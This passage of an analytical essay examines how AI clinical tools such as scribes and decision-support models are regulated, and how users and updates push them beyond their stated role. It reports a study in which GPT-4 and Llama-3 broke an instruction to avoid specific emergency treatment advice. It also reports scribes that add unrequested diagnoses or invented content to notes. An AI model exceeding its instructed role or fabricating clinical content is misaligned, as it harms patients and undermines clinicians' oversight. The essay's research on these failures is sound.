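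The American exemption therefore assumes a large part of premise D. Software is exempt from device regulation because a professional is supposed to be able to check it, but the exemption does not require anyone to show how many errors professionals catch.

### Two identical scribes in Britain

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. British officials call the underlying technology ambient voice technology. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medical device regulator, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, guidance on which scribes count as medical devices. Whether a scribe counts depends on its intended purpose, including any claims on the maker's website.

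Two of the MHRA's nine examples show that a maker's wording can determine whether a product is a medical device. In Example 2, a scribe summarises a conversation between a clinician and a patient, and the clinician reviews and corrects the summary before it goes into the record. This scribe is not a medical device because its maker intends it only to help with administrative work. The scribe in Example 7 has identical functions, but it is a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

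The claim might also affect how strictly the law treats the product. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs at least in class IIa, so an outside body must certify it. Under the MHRA's rules, a product can count as allowing direct diagnosis because its maker claims that it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks. The MHRA does not assign a class to the scribe in Example 7, but "guides diagnosis" looks like such a claim, and the maker could avoid certification by removing it while leaving the software unchanged.

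This result has some justification. Advertising affects how people use a product, and a doctor who has heard that a scribe guides diagnosis may trust its summaries more than a doctor who thinks of it as a typist. A company that promises better outcomes should also have to show that it delivers them. However, the two scribes make the same errors. They omit the same symptoms and record the same wrong doses, so patients face the same risk from both if users read the drafts equally carefully.

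The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects on these grounds. It fears that regulators could treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them, rather than how they function in clinical practice. In the College's view, even a modest scribe does more than transcribe, because it selects what is important enough to include in the summary, and a doctor may later base a diagnosis on that selection. The College calls such software decision support "in all but name". For example, the patient with the cough might mention in passing that he has lost weight. If the scribe leaves this out and the doctor doesn't notice, the next doctor who opens the record will see an ordinary cough.

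The College also expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospital trusts. Suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a class I device, the lowest class, to join a list of approved National Health Service (NHS) suppliers. Suppliers of summarising tools no longer have to meet that condition. The old rule brought every listed scribe under the device regulations, though it did not guarantee an independent examination, because class I devices need no certificate from an outside body.

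A letter that NHS England and the MHRA sent to hospitals the same day, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), supports part of this concern. Hospitals remain responsible for using scribes safely, whether or not the product counts as a medical device. They must also have a process for reviewing any change in functions that could alter a product's legal status. Users must review and approve whatever a scribe produces before anyone relies on it for patient care, so much of the burden falls on them when a scribe is outside the device rules.

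Many scribes run on general-purpose language models, which can suggest a diagnosis if someone asks. Judging products by raw capability alone would make nearly all of these scribes medical devices, even one whose maker had blocked every clinical question. The College's argument is more persuasive as a demand to test what a product does in normal use, with its actual settings and screens.

The MHRA partly takes this approach. In its Example 6, the maker describes its scribe as an administrative tool and disclaims any clinical suggestions. But the screen shows "generated insights" with possible diagnoses and treatments, and sales staff promote the feature. A warning beside the insights says they are not meant to replace traditional methods of diagnosis or treatment. The MHRA still classes the product as a medical device, because a general disclaimer cannot cancel a medical claim that the maker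 makes or implies elsewhere. The hospital's assistant would presumably be classed as a device too if its notes ended with treatment plans that the doctor never mentioned and the maker promoted them as a feature.

The MHRA also ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction. Makers should first design the product to prevent harm, or add other protections, including against misuse they can reasonably foresee. Suppose the maker of a scribe knows that doctors will ask it about doses. The maker could print "not for dosing advice" under the text box, or build the scribe to decline dosing questions. The MHRA would expect the maker to consider building the scribe to decline before relying on the warning.

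These safeguards make it harder to disguise a clinical product as an administrative one. They help less with the scribe in Example 2, which is described accurately but can still produce misleading summaries. Because makers can add functions later, the MHRA tells them to reassess a product every time they change it.

### The exemptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers far more than medicine. It lists eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, in which certain uses of AI count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, must meet requirements on such matters as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. But *Article 6*, as published by the European Commission, exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including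 because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system is intended for at least one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of something a person has already done;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
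- preparing for an assessment that the act lists as high-risk.

An employer with 2,000 job applications might use a program to copy dates and qualifications from each CV into a standard form. This is probably a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines give converting unstructured data into structured data as an example. If the program instead scores each applicant's reliability from personal data, it is profiling people, which always makes a system on the list high-risk, even if a recruiter reads every score before choosing whom to interview. The EU's highest court reasoned in a related way in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, when it treated a credit score as a decision in itself if lenders draw strongly on it.

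Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify and must document their reasoning before the product goes on sale, so they again have an incentive to describe it modestly. The Commission tried to close some of the gaps with its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. According to the draft, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. Such involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but it doesn't change the system's purpose. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, and therefore as a poor reason to reclassify them.

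In the US, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation is one of the conditions that can take software out of device regulation, but under the Commission's draft, the presence of a reviewer does not by itself have that effect.

Under the draft, companies also could not avoid high-risk classification by dividing a system into harmless-looking pieces. One module could extract data from CVs, a second could compare the data with the job description, and a third could sort the results. Each might sound preparatory, but if together they materially influence who gets an interview, the Commission would assess them as one high-risk system. It would treat AI agents that work together the same way. Disclaimers and narrow descriptions don't prevent that classification either, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*.

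None of the four exemptions applies to medical devices. A separate rule in Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A scribe's classification therefore depends on whether medical device law covers it, which in turn depends on the maker's intended purpose.

The EU recently gave intended purpose more weight in the definition of a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limited the term to systems that could harm people or property, because the European Parliament and Council thought the old definition was too broad. Under the preamble, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or efficiency do not count. This gives a company whose software is part of a regulated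 machine another reason to describe the software as assistance.

### When a deployer changes the purpose

The organisation that uses a system can also change its purpose. Suppose a company buys a general chatbot for writing emails, and its personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of the system's provider, normally its developer. The company would then have those duties even though it did not build the chatbot and may know little about how it works.

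When someone else turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider is no longer responsible as the provider of that system, but it has to help. Since the amendments of July 2026, the EU AI Act specifies that this includes handing over enough technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Developers of general tools have an obvious reason to put this in their terms. An employer that repurposes a chatbot with such terms would have the provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

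Article 25 gives organisations a good reason to avoid deliberately changing a system's purpose. It is less clear how the article applies when staff start using a system differently without the organisation deciding that they should. For example, one recruiter might paste 30 CVs into the chatbot on a busy day. The article does not specify how much informal use of this kind would mean that the company has modified the system's intended purpose. An employer that never checks how its staff use the chatbot may not even know that this is happening.

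These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review notes that the later date covers medical devices. Until the relevant date, an employer or hospital in the EU cannot assume that a provider has met the act's high-risk requirements, even if the product is labelled accurately.

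### Whether a language model can have a fixed purpose

American, British and European regulators start from the maker's stated purpose for a product. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that this starting point fails for language models, including those specially trained for medicine.

The usual method of managing risk under EU device law has been called "forward-walking". The maker defines the intended use, estimates the risks of that use, reduces them, and then monitors the product. The later steps all depend on how the intended use is defined. If a device only detects lung cancer on X-rays, for instance, its maker can test it on patients with and without lung cancer, measure how often it errs, and warn doctors about the cases it handles badly.

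Onitiu and colleagues then imagine that the device is a language model. A general practitioner uploads a patient's records and chest X-ray and asks for an assessment. The maker intends the model to help with referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. One doctor asks for a report on signs of lung cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess using the patient's notes. To answer the second request, the model has to distinguish between cancer, an abscess and empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. It is now assessing lung disease in general, although the maker defined and tested it for suspected cancer. Onitiu and colleagues say that the prompt has introduced a new intended use, even though nobody installed an update or changed a setting.

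They add that attempts to fix one problem can widen the product's scope. Suppose the model invents symptoms of pneumonia that are absent from the patient's notes and then wrongly diagnoses empyema. If the maker trains it on more examples of empyema, its answers about that disease may improve, but it may still invent symptoms, and the maker will have optimised it for a task outside the stated purpose.

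Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers explore what a model can do and which uses could follow before they settle on an intended use. Makers would then specify which questions the model may answer and how doctors should phrase them. They would also record the risks that remain for each kind of question, and monitor the model in use for made-up information and systematic misuse. The paper is a legal and conceptual argument built around a hypothetical device. It explains how a prompt can take a model outside its tested purpose, but gives no figures on how often this happens.

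In a reply, *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* (2025), Smith and Price doubt that the problem is so new. Doctors have long prescribed drugs and used devices "off-label", for purposes the maker did not state. Regulators accept this, though with some debate, and leave many such choices to the practice of medicine, which has its own constraints. Smith and Price think this experience should guide the treatment of language models.

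They concede that language models have a wider range of possible uses than older products, and that open-ended dialogue blurs the line between what a model can do and what its maker intends. They conclude instead that more effort should go into monitoring after release, because regulation might become "unworkable" if a maker had to foresee and assess every use before the product went on sale. Sometimes the maker can do this monitoring, but often it will fall to health systems.

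Part of the disagreement comes from the term "intended use". In British law a prompt cannot create an intended use, because the intended purpose comes from the maker's own materials, and the MHRA states that misuse by users does not inherently add a new purpose. The doctor's question about an abscess changes the *actual* use. With that correction, Onitiu and colleagues are still right on their main point, that an accurate label may give a hospital very little information about what a language model will end up doing.

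The comparison with off-label drugs is helpful but incomplete. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label usually knows she is doing so, and some of the earlier trial findings on side effects still apply. A doctor who rewords a prompt may not notice that she is now using the model for a purpose it wasn't tested for, and its accuracy on lung cancer may be a poor guide to its accuracy on abscesses. General-purpose chatbots resemble off-label drugs even less. Their makers state that nobody should use them for clinical decisions, yet people increasingly consult them about their health, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026.

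Software has an advantage over drugs because it can record every request. If the hospital's assistant kept a log, staff could sample 500 requests a month, subject to privacy rules, and count how many were for something other than drafting notes. If 25 were, the rate would be 5%, the figure assumed in the earlier arithmetic. A maker that receives no logs from its customers could not do this count, which supports Smith and Price's view that health systems will often have to do this work.

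## Users who work around a limit or put a system to new uses

Even an accurate label limits a system only if users keep to the role it describes. Premise B assumes that they do. Users can depart from the role in three ways. A workaround skips a safeguard, which lowers the catch rate. Repurposing adds a task, on which the system may make more errors. Shadow use involves a tool the organisation hasn't approved, so nobody there can count its errors.

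Hospitals dealt with workarounds long before they had language models. Workarounds are easy to observe in barcode checks on medicines, because the correct procedure is a fixed list of steps and an observer can see which ones a nurse skips.

### How barcode checking works

A barcode system is meant to ensure that the right patient gets the right drug, in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time. The nurse works through seven steps:

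1. She scans her own ID badge to open the system.
2. She collects the medicines from the supply area.
3. She compares each label with the patient's electronic medication record.
4. She scans the barcode on each medicine.
5. She scans the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. She gives the medicine.
7. She records that she has given it.

If the medicine doesn't match the order or the patient, the computer beeps or shows a warning. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the warning and enter a reason. The nurse can also override the system when a barcode won't scan.

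The software has a supporting role here, since it warns and the nurse decides. But it checks her work, whereas the doctor in the clinic checks the assistant's work. A hospital therefore can't use barcode studies to estimate what share of an AI system's errors its doctors will catch. The studies are better evidence on whether trained professionals follow a safety procedure that their employer requires.

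### Fifteen workarounds and their causes

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and reviewed a month of computer logs from four hospitals.

They found 15 types of workaround. Nurses sometimes skipped a step, such as scanning the wristband, or did one too early, for instance by recording a tablet as taken before the patient had swallowed it. Some also invented steps, such as sticking copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply cupboards or their own belt rings, which let them scan a barcode without going near the patient.

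Koppel and colleagues traced these practices to 31 causes, many of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some barcodes were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

The logs covered about 308,000 doses, and nurses had overridden the system for 10.3% of them. In roughly three-quarters of these cases, they said the barcode would not scan. They said the medicine didn't need scanning in only three entries. Nurses chose or typed these reasons themselves, and "would not scan" is an easy one to give, so they may have been less diligent than the logs suggest. But the observers also saw plenty of equipment that didn't work.

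In one workaround, nurses scanned medicines in the hallway because the computer that receives the scans was on a cart that was too big for the patient's room or had to stay plugged into a hallway socket. They then carried the medicines and the scanner into the room and scanned the patient there. If a nurse brings the wrong patient's medicines, the computer detects the mismatch but displays the alarm on a screen she can't see. The patient may then get somebody else's drug even though the nurse has made every scan the hospital requires.

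Koppel and colleagues saw nurses do this, but they inferred the danger by working out which errors each workaround could cause. They did not count the errors it did cause.

The problem extends beyond five American hospitals. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. All 11 studies found barriers to using the systems as intended, and eight reported that staff responded with workarounds. The barriers included too few scanners, carts that could not enter isolation rooms, and similar beeps for completed and wrong scans.

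### How often nurses skipped the check

In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) measured how often workarounds happened in four Dutch hospitals and whether errors accompanied them. Three trained pharmacy students went with nurses on their medication rounds. The nurses knew that someone was watching them but not exactly what the student was recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the doctors' orders and with the ward's procedures, and counted departures from those procedures as workarounds.

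The students observed 5,793 administrations of medicine to 1,230 patients, and 62.7% involved at least one workaround. (The 2018 paper's abstract also gives a figure of 66%, but the team's published counts support 62.7%.) The most common workarounds were procedural, such as not scanning at all, and occurred in 36% of the cases with a workaround. In another 28%, the nurse didn't scan the patient because the patient had no wristband.

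To decide how many observations they needed, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues assumed in their 2017 protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, that 8% of administrations would involve a workaround. The actual share was nearly eight times as high. If specialists can be that far off, a hospital manager's guess about how staff use an AI assistant is probably unreliable too.

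The odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06). The ratio of the risks is smaller. For example, if 10% of administrations without a workaround contained an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply about 25% with one.

It is less clear that the workarounds caused the errors. A rushed nurse may be more likely both to skip a scan and to forget a tablet. Of the errors the students recorded, 78% were omissions, in which a patient missed a prescribed medicine, and 6% were wrong doses. The most obvious use of scanning is to stop a nurse from giving the wrong medicine or dose, and a forgotten tablet is never scanned. A common cause, such as workload, could therefore explain part of the association.

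A safeguard can still be useful when people often work around it. The protocol cites earlier studies in which the rate of medication errors fell from 14.4% to 9.9% after hospitals introduced barcode checking. The 9.9% includes any errors that workarounds caused, so hospitals cut errors by nearly a third with a check that staff probably did not always follow.

### What predicted a workaround

The Dutch team later studied which conditions were associated with nurses departing from the procedure, in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020). Staffing had the strongest association. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. They were also 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the early morning round, and higher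 on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays.

A nurse's experience did not predict workarounds, and neither did the type of ward or the number of medicines per patient. The results suggest that hospitals should look first at workload rather than more training, which would have been an obvious remedy if novices had been responsible for most of the workarounds.

The estimate for staffing is uncertain, however, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 10.8. The study also covered only four hospitals, each with different software. Two averaged six or more patients per nurse and the other two averaged four or five, so some of the apparent effect of staffing could come from something else about the two busier hospitals, such as a clumsier scanner.

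Still, the result suggests a problem for any limit that depends on what users do. Hospitals often buy an AI assistant because their doctors are short of time, and that same shortage may lead doctors to skip the review that makes the assistant safe. A trial on a quiet ward could therefore overstate how often doctors on a busy ward would do the review.

### Why careful nurses do it

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds*, give an explanation for counts like these other than widespread carelessness among nurses. They observed nurses on 91 full or partial shifts in two Australian hospitals, interviewed 46 people and held seven focus groups. Judging by the ethics approval numbers, the fieldwork probably dates from around 2010, so the equipment was old by publication, but the dilemmas nurses described don't depend much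 on it.

Some nurses broke one safety rule to follow another. For example, when a patient had an antibiotic-resistant infection, a nurse might leave the computer at the door so that it wouldn't carry bacteria to the next room, but then she could not check the medicine against the record at the bedside. To reduce this risk, nurses labelled medicine cups, memorised the order, or had a colleague stand at the door and read the record aloud.

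In other cases a doctor's order had expired and no doctor was available to renew it. The nurse might harm the patient by withholding the medicine, but might get in trouble for giving it if anything went wrong. Nurses also believed that managers tolerated some workarounds while the ward ran smoothly but would not defend the nurse after an accident.

The software created some of the pressure. At one hospital, a clock symbol appeared beside the name of any patient whose medicine was overdue. Colleagues could see it and work out which nurse was responsible, and nurses there took it as a sign of personal failure. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and nurses mostly thought of it as a reminder. To avoid being late, nurses at both hospitals prepared several patients' medicines at once, and some marked a medicine as "delayed" to make the alert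 disappear.

A hospital could easily repeat this mistake with an AI assistant. If the hospital displayed the number of unsigned drafts beside each doctor's name, the quickest way for a doctor to lower her number would be to sign drafts without reading them.

Nurses disagreed about whether workarounds showed skill or were lapses. Some admired wards that kept strictly to policy, while others pointed out that nurses on one such ward worked through their breaks and stayed late. Many lowered their voices when the subject came up, and some denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers had routinely seen. A hospital that relies on asking staff whether they follow the rules will therefore probably overestimate how often they do.

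### Whether an instruction keeps a language model in its role

Users can repurpose a system without skipping a step because, as Onitiu and colleagues argued, one prompt can take a model outside its tested purpose. A hospital might try to prevent this by instructing the model to decline requests outside that purpose. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether such an instruction works in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*.

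The researchers used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They began each conversation by telling the model that it was a decision support tool in an outpatient office, without FDA authorisation as a medical device. They instructed it to support professionals without directing them, and to avoid specific instructions on diagnosis or treatment, especially in urgent cases. They then asked for advice about preventive care, and then about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model.

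On preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the role. Llama-3 sometimes began to give specific advice, but a refusal then replaced the text on the screen. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment that would make software a medical device under the FDA's guidance. The researchers repeated the test with 48 examples of permitted and forbidden answers from that guidance and got the same overall rates.

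They had also prepared a plea from a desperate intern who didn't know what to do, in case the models didn't give device-like advice without it. The models usually gave such advice without the plea, and GPT-4 gave it less often after the plea (80%) than before (100%).

The FDA has since revised its guidance, but it still considers software for urgent decisions a device, so the emergency answers would presumably fail today too.

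A model can leave its role without giving bad advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions to be clinically appropriate. That seems generous to Llama-3, because their own table shows that it recommended aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and an opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat, and for a stroke, which aspirin can make worse if bleeding caused it.

The study tested versions of the two models from May and October 2024, so it does not show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 would keep to the same instruction. Better models may follow instructions more reliably, but they may also be quicker to recognise that a patient is in danger and that a refusal could be harmful. A hospital could find out by repeating the test on the model it plans to buy, which would take only 25 short conversations (five scenarios, run five times each). It should also try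 other wordings, which Weissman and colleagues say they did not test.

The problem extends to products for the public. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot service for health questions, has no real safeguards against large-scale use for unintended purposes, and they want the FDA to intervene. Their article is an opinion piece, and the danger it describes is a prediction about what users will do.

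### Physicians and unapproved tools

Even if a hospital fully confines its own AI assistant to a supporting role, staff can still use other AI tools on their phones. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 357 Swedish physicians between December 2023 and January 2024 about how AI had changed their work. While sorting the written answers, they noticed that physicians were describing tools that nobody had procured or certified for medical use, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. They then restarted the analysis to focus on the use of these tools.

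Physicians consulted the tools about diagnoses, as they might a colleague, especially for rare conditions and puzzling symptoms. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, after removing identifying details, and asked for possible diagnoses. Another used a chatbot to turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Others wanted to keep up with research or were simply curious, and several had programmed their own tools.

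The survey cannot show how common any of this was, because only physicians who already used some form of AI could take part. The answers are also nearly three years old.

*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey at one large US teaching hospital, which had not endorsed any AI tool for clinical work. The survey went out in August 2025 to all 70 of the hospital's hospitalists, clinicians who look after patients during a hospital stay. Of the 54 who replied, 36 (66.7%) used AI in their clinical work. Even if none of the 16 who didn't reply used it, the share would be 51% of all 70.

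Of the 36 users, 32 asked AI miscellaneous clinical questions, such as about rare side effects. Thirty-one used it to list possible diagnoses, and 31 used it to choose tests or treatments. Only 16 used it to write educational material for patients. Most used it for no more than a quarter of the relevant work. Bagla and colleagues had expected younger and less experienced clinicians to use AI more but found no significant difference, though they could easily have missed one with a sample of 54.

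In the American survey, most users (28 of 36) chose OpenEvidence, a free tool for medical professionals that draws on medical journals. They used it for roughly what its maker built it to do, but without their hospital's approval, which is shadow use without repurposing. In the Swedish survey, a physician who asked ChatGPT for a diagnosis was doing both, because the employer had not approved the product and it was not certified for medical purposes. Doing both seems riskier, although neither survey measured how often the answers were wrong or whether patients came to harm.

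Users may also have reasons to keep quiet about how they use a system. Bagla and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians gave lower competence ratings to hypothetical colleagues who relied on AI as their main tool for decisions. An anonymous survey reduces this problem, but a manager who asks in a meeting may get the same denials that Debono and colleagues heard from nurses.

### The case for letting users depart from the role

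Some departures from a limit help patients. A bystander who asks a chatbot about a collapsed stranger may learn to call an ambulance and start chest compressions. Weissman and colleagues point out that much of the emergency advice in their test was suitable for bystanders, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instruction perfectly would have withheld this advice. Other suggestions, such as inserting an intravenous line, were suitable only for a trained clinician, so the value of an answer can depend on who asks.

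Opinion is divided on how freely clinicians should be able to put AI systems to new uses. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked 42 people in Britain, mostly patients and health professionals, about a proposed rule that professionals should use an AI system only for the purpose it was designed for. Some respondents thought the rule would stifle innovation, and one compared using a system for other purposes to prescribing diabetes medicines for weight loss. Others said the designed purpose is the one that somebody has probably evaluated. Supporters of flexibility accepted that it carries risk, and one participant suggested requiring ethical approval. The survey was a small pilot, so the arguments it collected are more useful than the balance of opinion it found.

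The argument for flexibility is strongest where the user can check the result, such as when a physician asks for a plain-language version of a radiology report she has read. It is weaker when she asks about a dose, because she may get no feedback if the answer is slightly wrong.

Designers can also learn about a role from the ways users depart from it. After Koppel and colleagues reported some of their findings, the makers of the barcode systems changed their hardware and software, and one group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines. Nurses who worked around dead scanners had, in effect, found the faults before the engineers did. Similarly, if 50 of every 1,000 requests to the drafting assistant are about treatment, the hospital has learned that its doctors need a quick source of advice on treatment and don't have a good one.

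Some workarounds are harder to defend. A nurse who scans a copy of a patient's barcode from a ring on her belt saves a walk, but the scan no longer confirms that she is beside the right patient. A hospital has to find out which obstacle led to the practice before it can decide whether to change the equipment or enforce the rule. It will learn more if staff can describe what they do without fear of punishment.

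### Whether tighter limits push people to unapproved tools

Petersson and colleagues warn that a ban may increase shadow use if physicians feel approved systems don't meet their needs. They recommend clear guidance on what is allowed, training, and supervised settings in which physicians can try new tools. This is plausible, and some of the Swedish physicians did seem to be filling gaps in what their employers provided. But the warning comes from a theory about conflicting demands on organisations. The survey did not compare workplaces with strict rules to those with loose ones, or follow any workplace before and after a ban.

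The American survey gives some support to each side. Two-thirds of respondents used AI although their hospital provided none, so a lack of approved tools clearly did not stop them. However, 7 of the 18 non-users cited the lack of hospital endorsement or availability as one reason, so official approval apparently does influence some people. The sample, from one hospital with 18 non-users, is too small to estimate reliably how many.

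In the earlier example, 50 stray questions about treatment left 5 uncaught errors. If the hospital blocks these questions, and doctors drop half of them and take the rest to an equally unreliable chatbot, the block halves the uncaught errors to 2.5. If the outside chatbot leaves twice as many uncaught errors per answer, moving half the questions to it leaves the total at 5, and moving more raises it. If doctors instead use a specialised medical tool that leaves a quarter as many uncaught errors per answer, the total falls to 1.25 even if they move all 50 questions.

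This calculation leaves out two drawbacks of moving. Patients' details may end up on a company's servers without the hospital's knowledge, and the hospital can no longer sample the questions to see what its doctors need.

A better test would follow several hospitals as they tighten or loosen the limits on an approved assistant, and measure the use of outside tools before and after each change. Anonymous surveys could cover use on personal phones, which hospital network records would miss. Until someone runs such a test, a hospital that blocks a popular use has reason to offer an approved tool for the same job at the same time.

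## How a role widens after deployment: the case of AI scribes

A supporting role can change after a hospital has approved it, even if every user follows the rules. Under Premise C, the role is still the same a year after the safety assessment. AI scribes are a good test of this premise because companies first sold many of them as note-takers and have since added other functions.

An AI scribe's role is usually modest at first. In November 2026, Canberra Health Services, a public health service in Australia, selected a locally made scribe called MedTalk AI. According to MacAndrew (2026), in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe*, it drafts notes, referral letters and care plans, and clinicians must approve each document before it enters the record. It does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment. These limits are clear, but the care plans will need monitoring. If the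 scribe adds a step the doctor never mentioned, it has given treatment advice, and the plan may look much the same as one that only records her decisions.

### From transcript to pre-filled order

Suppose the hospital's drafting assistant gains functions one at a time, and the man with the two-month cough from the earlier example mentions in passing that he has lost weight.

At first the scribe only types out the conversation, so it can mishear or drop a word. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. A doctor who remembers the visit can notice such an error, and anyone with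 the original result or a recording can confirm it.

When the assistant starts to write summaries, it has to choose what to leave out. One summary in the Healthwatch cases omitted a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Another said a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. If the summary leaves out the man's weight loss, the doctor may still notice, but an omission is harder to spot than a wrong word because nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

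The assistant may next begin to suggest codes, the standard labels that hospitals use for billing and statistics. Australia's regulator of medical devices, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), treats code suggestions as administrative if they match terms used in the consultation and a health professional confirms them. But if the doctor says "it could be asthma", the assistant might suggest the code for asthma. She may pay little attention to codes, and the first person to notice the mistake could be a nurse who invites the patient to an asthma check-up.

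Prompts about gaps can concern the paperwork or the patient's care. "Smoking history is blank" is an administrative check under the TGA's guidance, whereas "this patient needs a chest X-ray" suggests an investigation and probably makes the product a medical device. Both might appear in the same yellow box on the screen. Prompts about care also make a new kind of error possible. If the assistant usually flags missing tests, a doctor may take the absence of a prompt to mean that nothing is missing.

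Once the assistant suggests diagnoses, it can be wrong even when the note is fully accurate. It might attribute the cough to the man's blood-pressure tablets. The doctor can judge this from her own knowledge, but if she agrees, no one may notice the mistake until another doctor finds a tumour months later.

Finally, the assistant fills in orders for tests and medicines, and a wrong suggestion needs only one click to take effect. A pharmacist may question a dose outside the normal range, but a laboratory has little reason to question a common blood test ordered for the wrong disease. The agent in one example from the TGA's guidance no longer has a supporting role, because it files its own transcripts, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them without any clinician's input.

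As the assistant's role widens, recordings of visits stop being enough to check its work. They can show whether transcripts, summaries and codes match what people said, but not whether the advice in care prompts, diagnoses and orders is right. An audit against recordings would therefore miss bad advice, just as it would miss the answers to stray questions in the earlier arithmetic.

### Four causes of role creep

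A scribe's role widens most visibly when an update adds a feature. Heidi, an Australian company, says doctors have used its scribe in more than 175 million patient encounters. In 2025 its chief executive, Thomas Kelly, said that Heidi had no features that would make it a medical device, and that the company would engage with the regulator if it ever introduced any, according to Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*. A year later the company raised US$340 million to turn the scribe into a "care partner" that suggests clinical decisions and takes "supervised action", according to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status* (2026). Kelly said he had always wanted to do more than write notes.

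If Heidi has the new functions assessed before release, adding them is growth rather than role creep. But its customers approved a note-taker, and each will have to decide whether that approval still covers the product.

A language model can also give advice that nobody asked for. In a 2025 passage quoted by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), the TGA reported that users said scribes "frequently" proposed diagnoses or treatments that the clinician hadn't stated. This is likely because medical notes usually end with a plan, so a model trained on many notes may supply one when the doctor didn't. Release notes wouldn't list this behaviour, and it could appear or disappear whenever the maker replaced the underlying model. However, "frequently" is imprecise, and the quoted passage doesn't distinguish unrequested advice from features that the makers built on purpose.

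Connecting a scribe to other systems changes its role too. Suppose a hospital lets its scribe, which has only summarised fifteen-minute conversations that the doctor heard, read patients' full records so that it can write better referral letters. The scribe now draws on twenty years of records, many of which the doctor has never read, so she can't check from memory whether it has picked the right details. In the TGA's example of a letter-writing scribe that is not a medical device, the product does not determine what is relevant in the patient's record. That condition looks hard to meet, because a specialist has no use for a letter that copies out the whole record. Somebody has to choose what to include, and a busy doctor will be tempted to leave that to the software.

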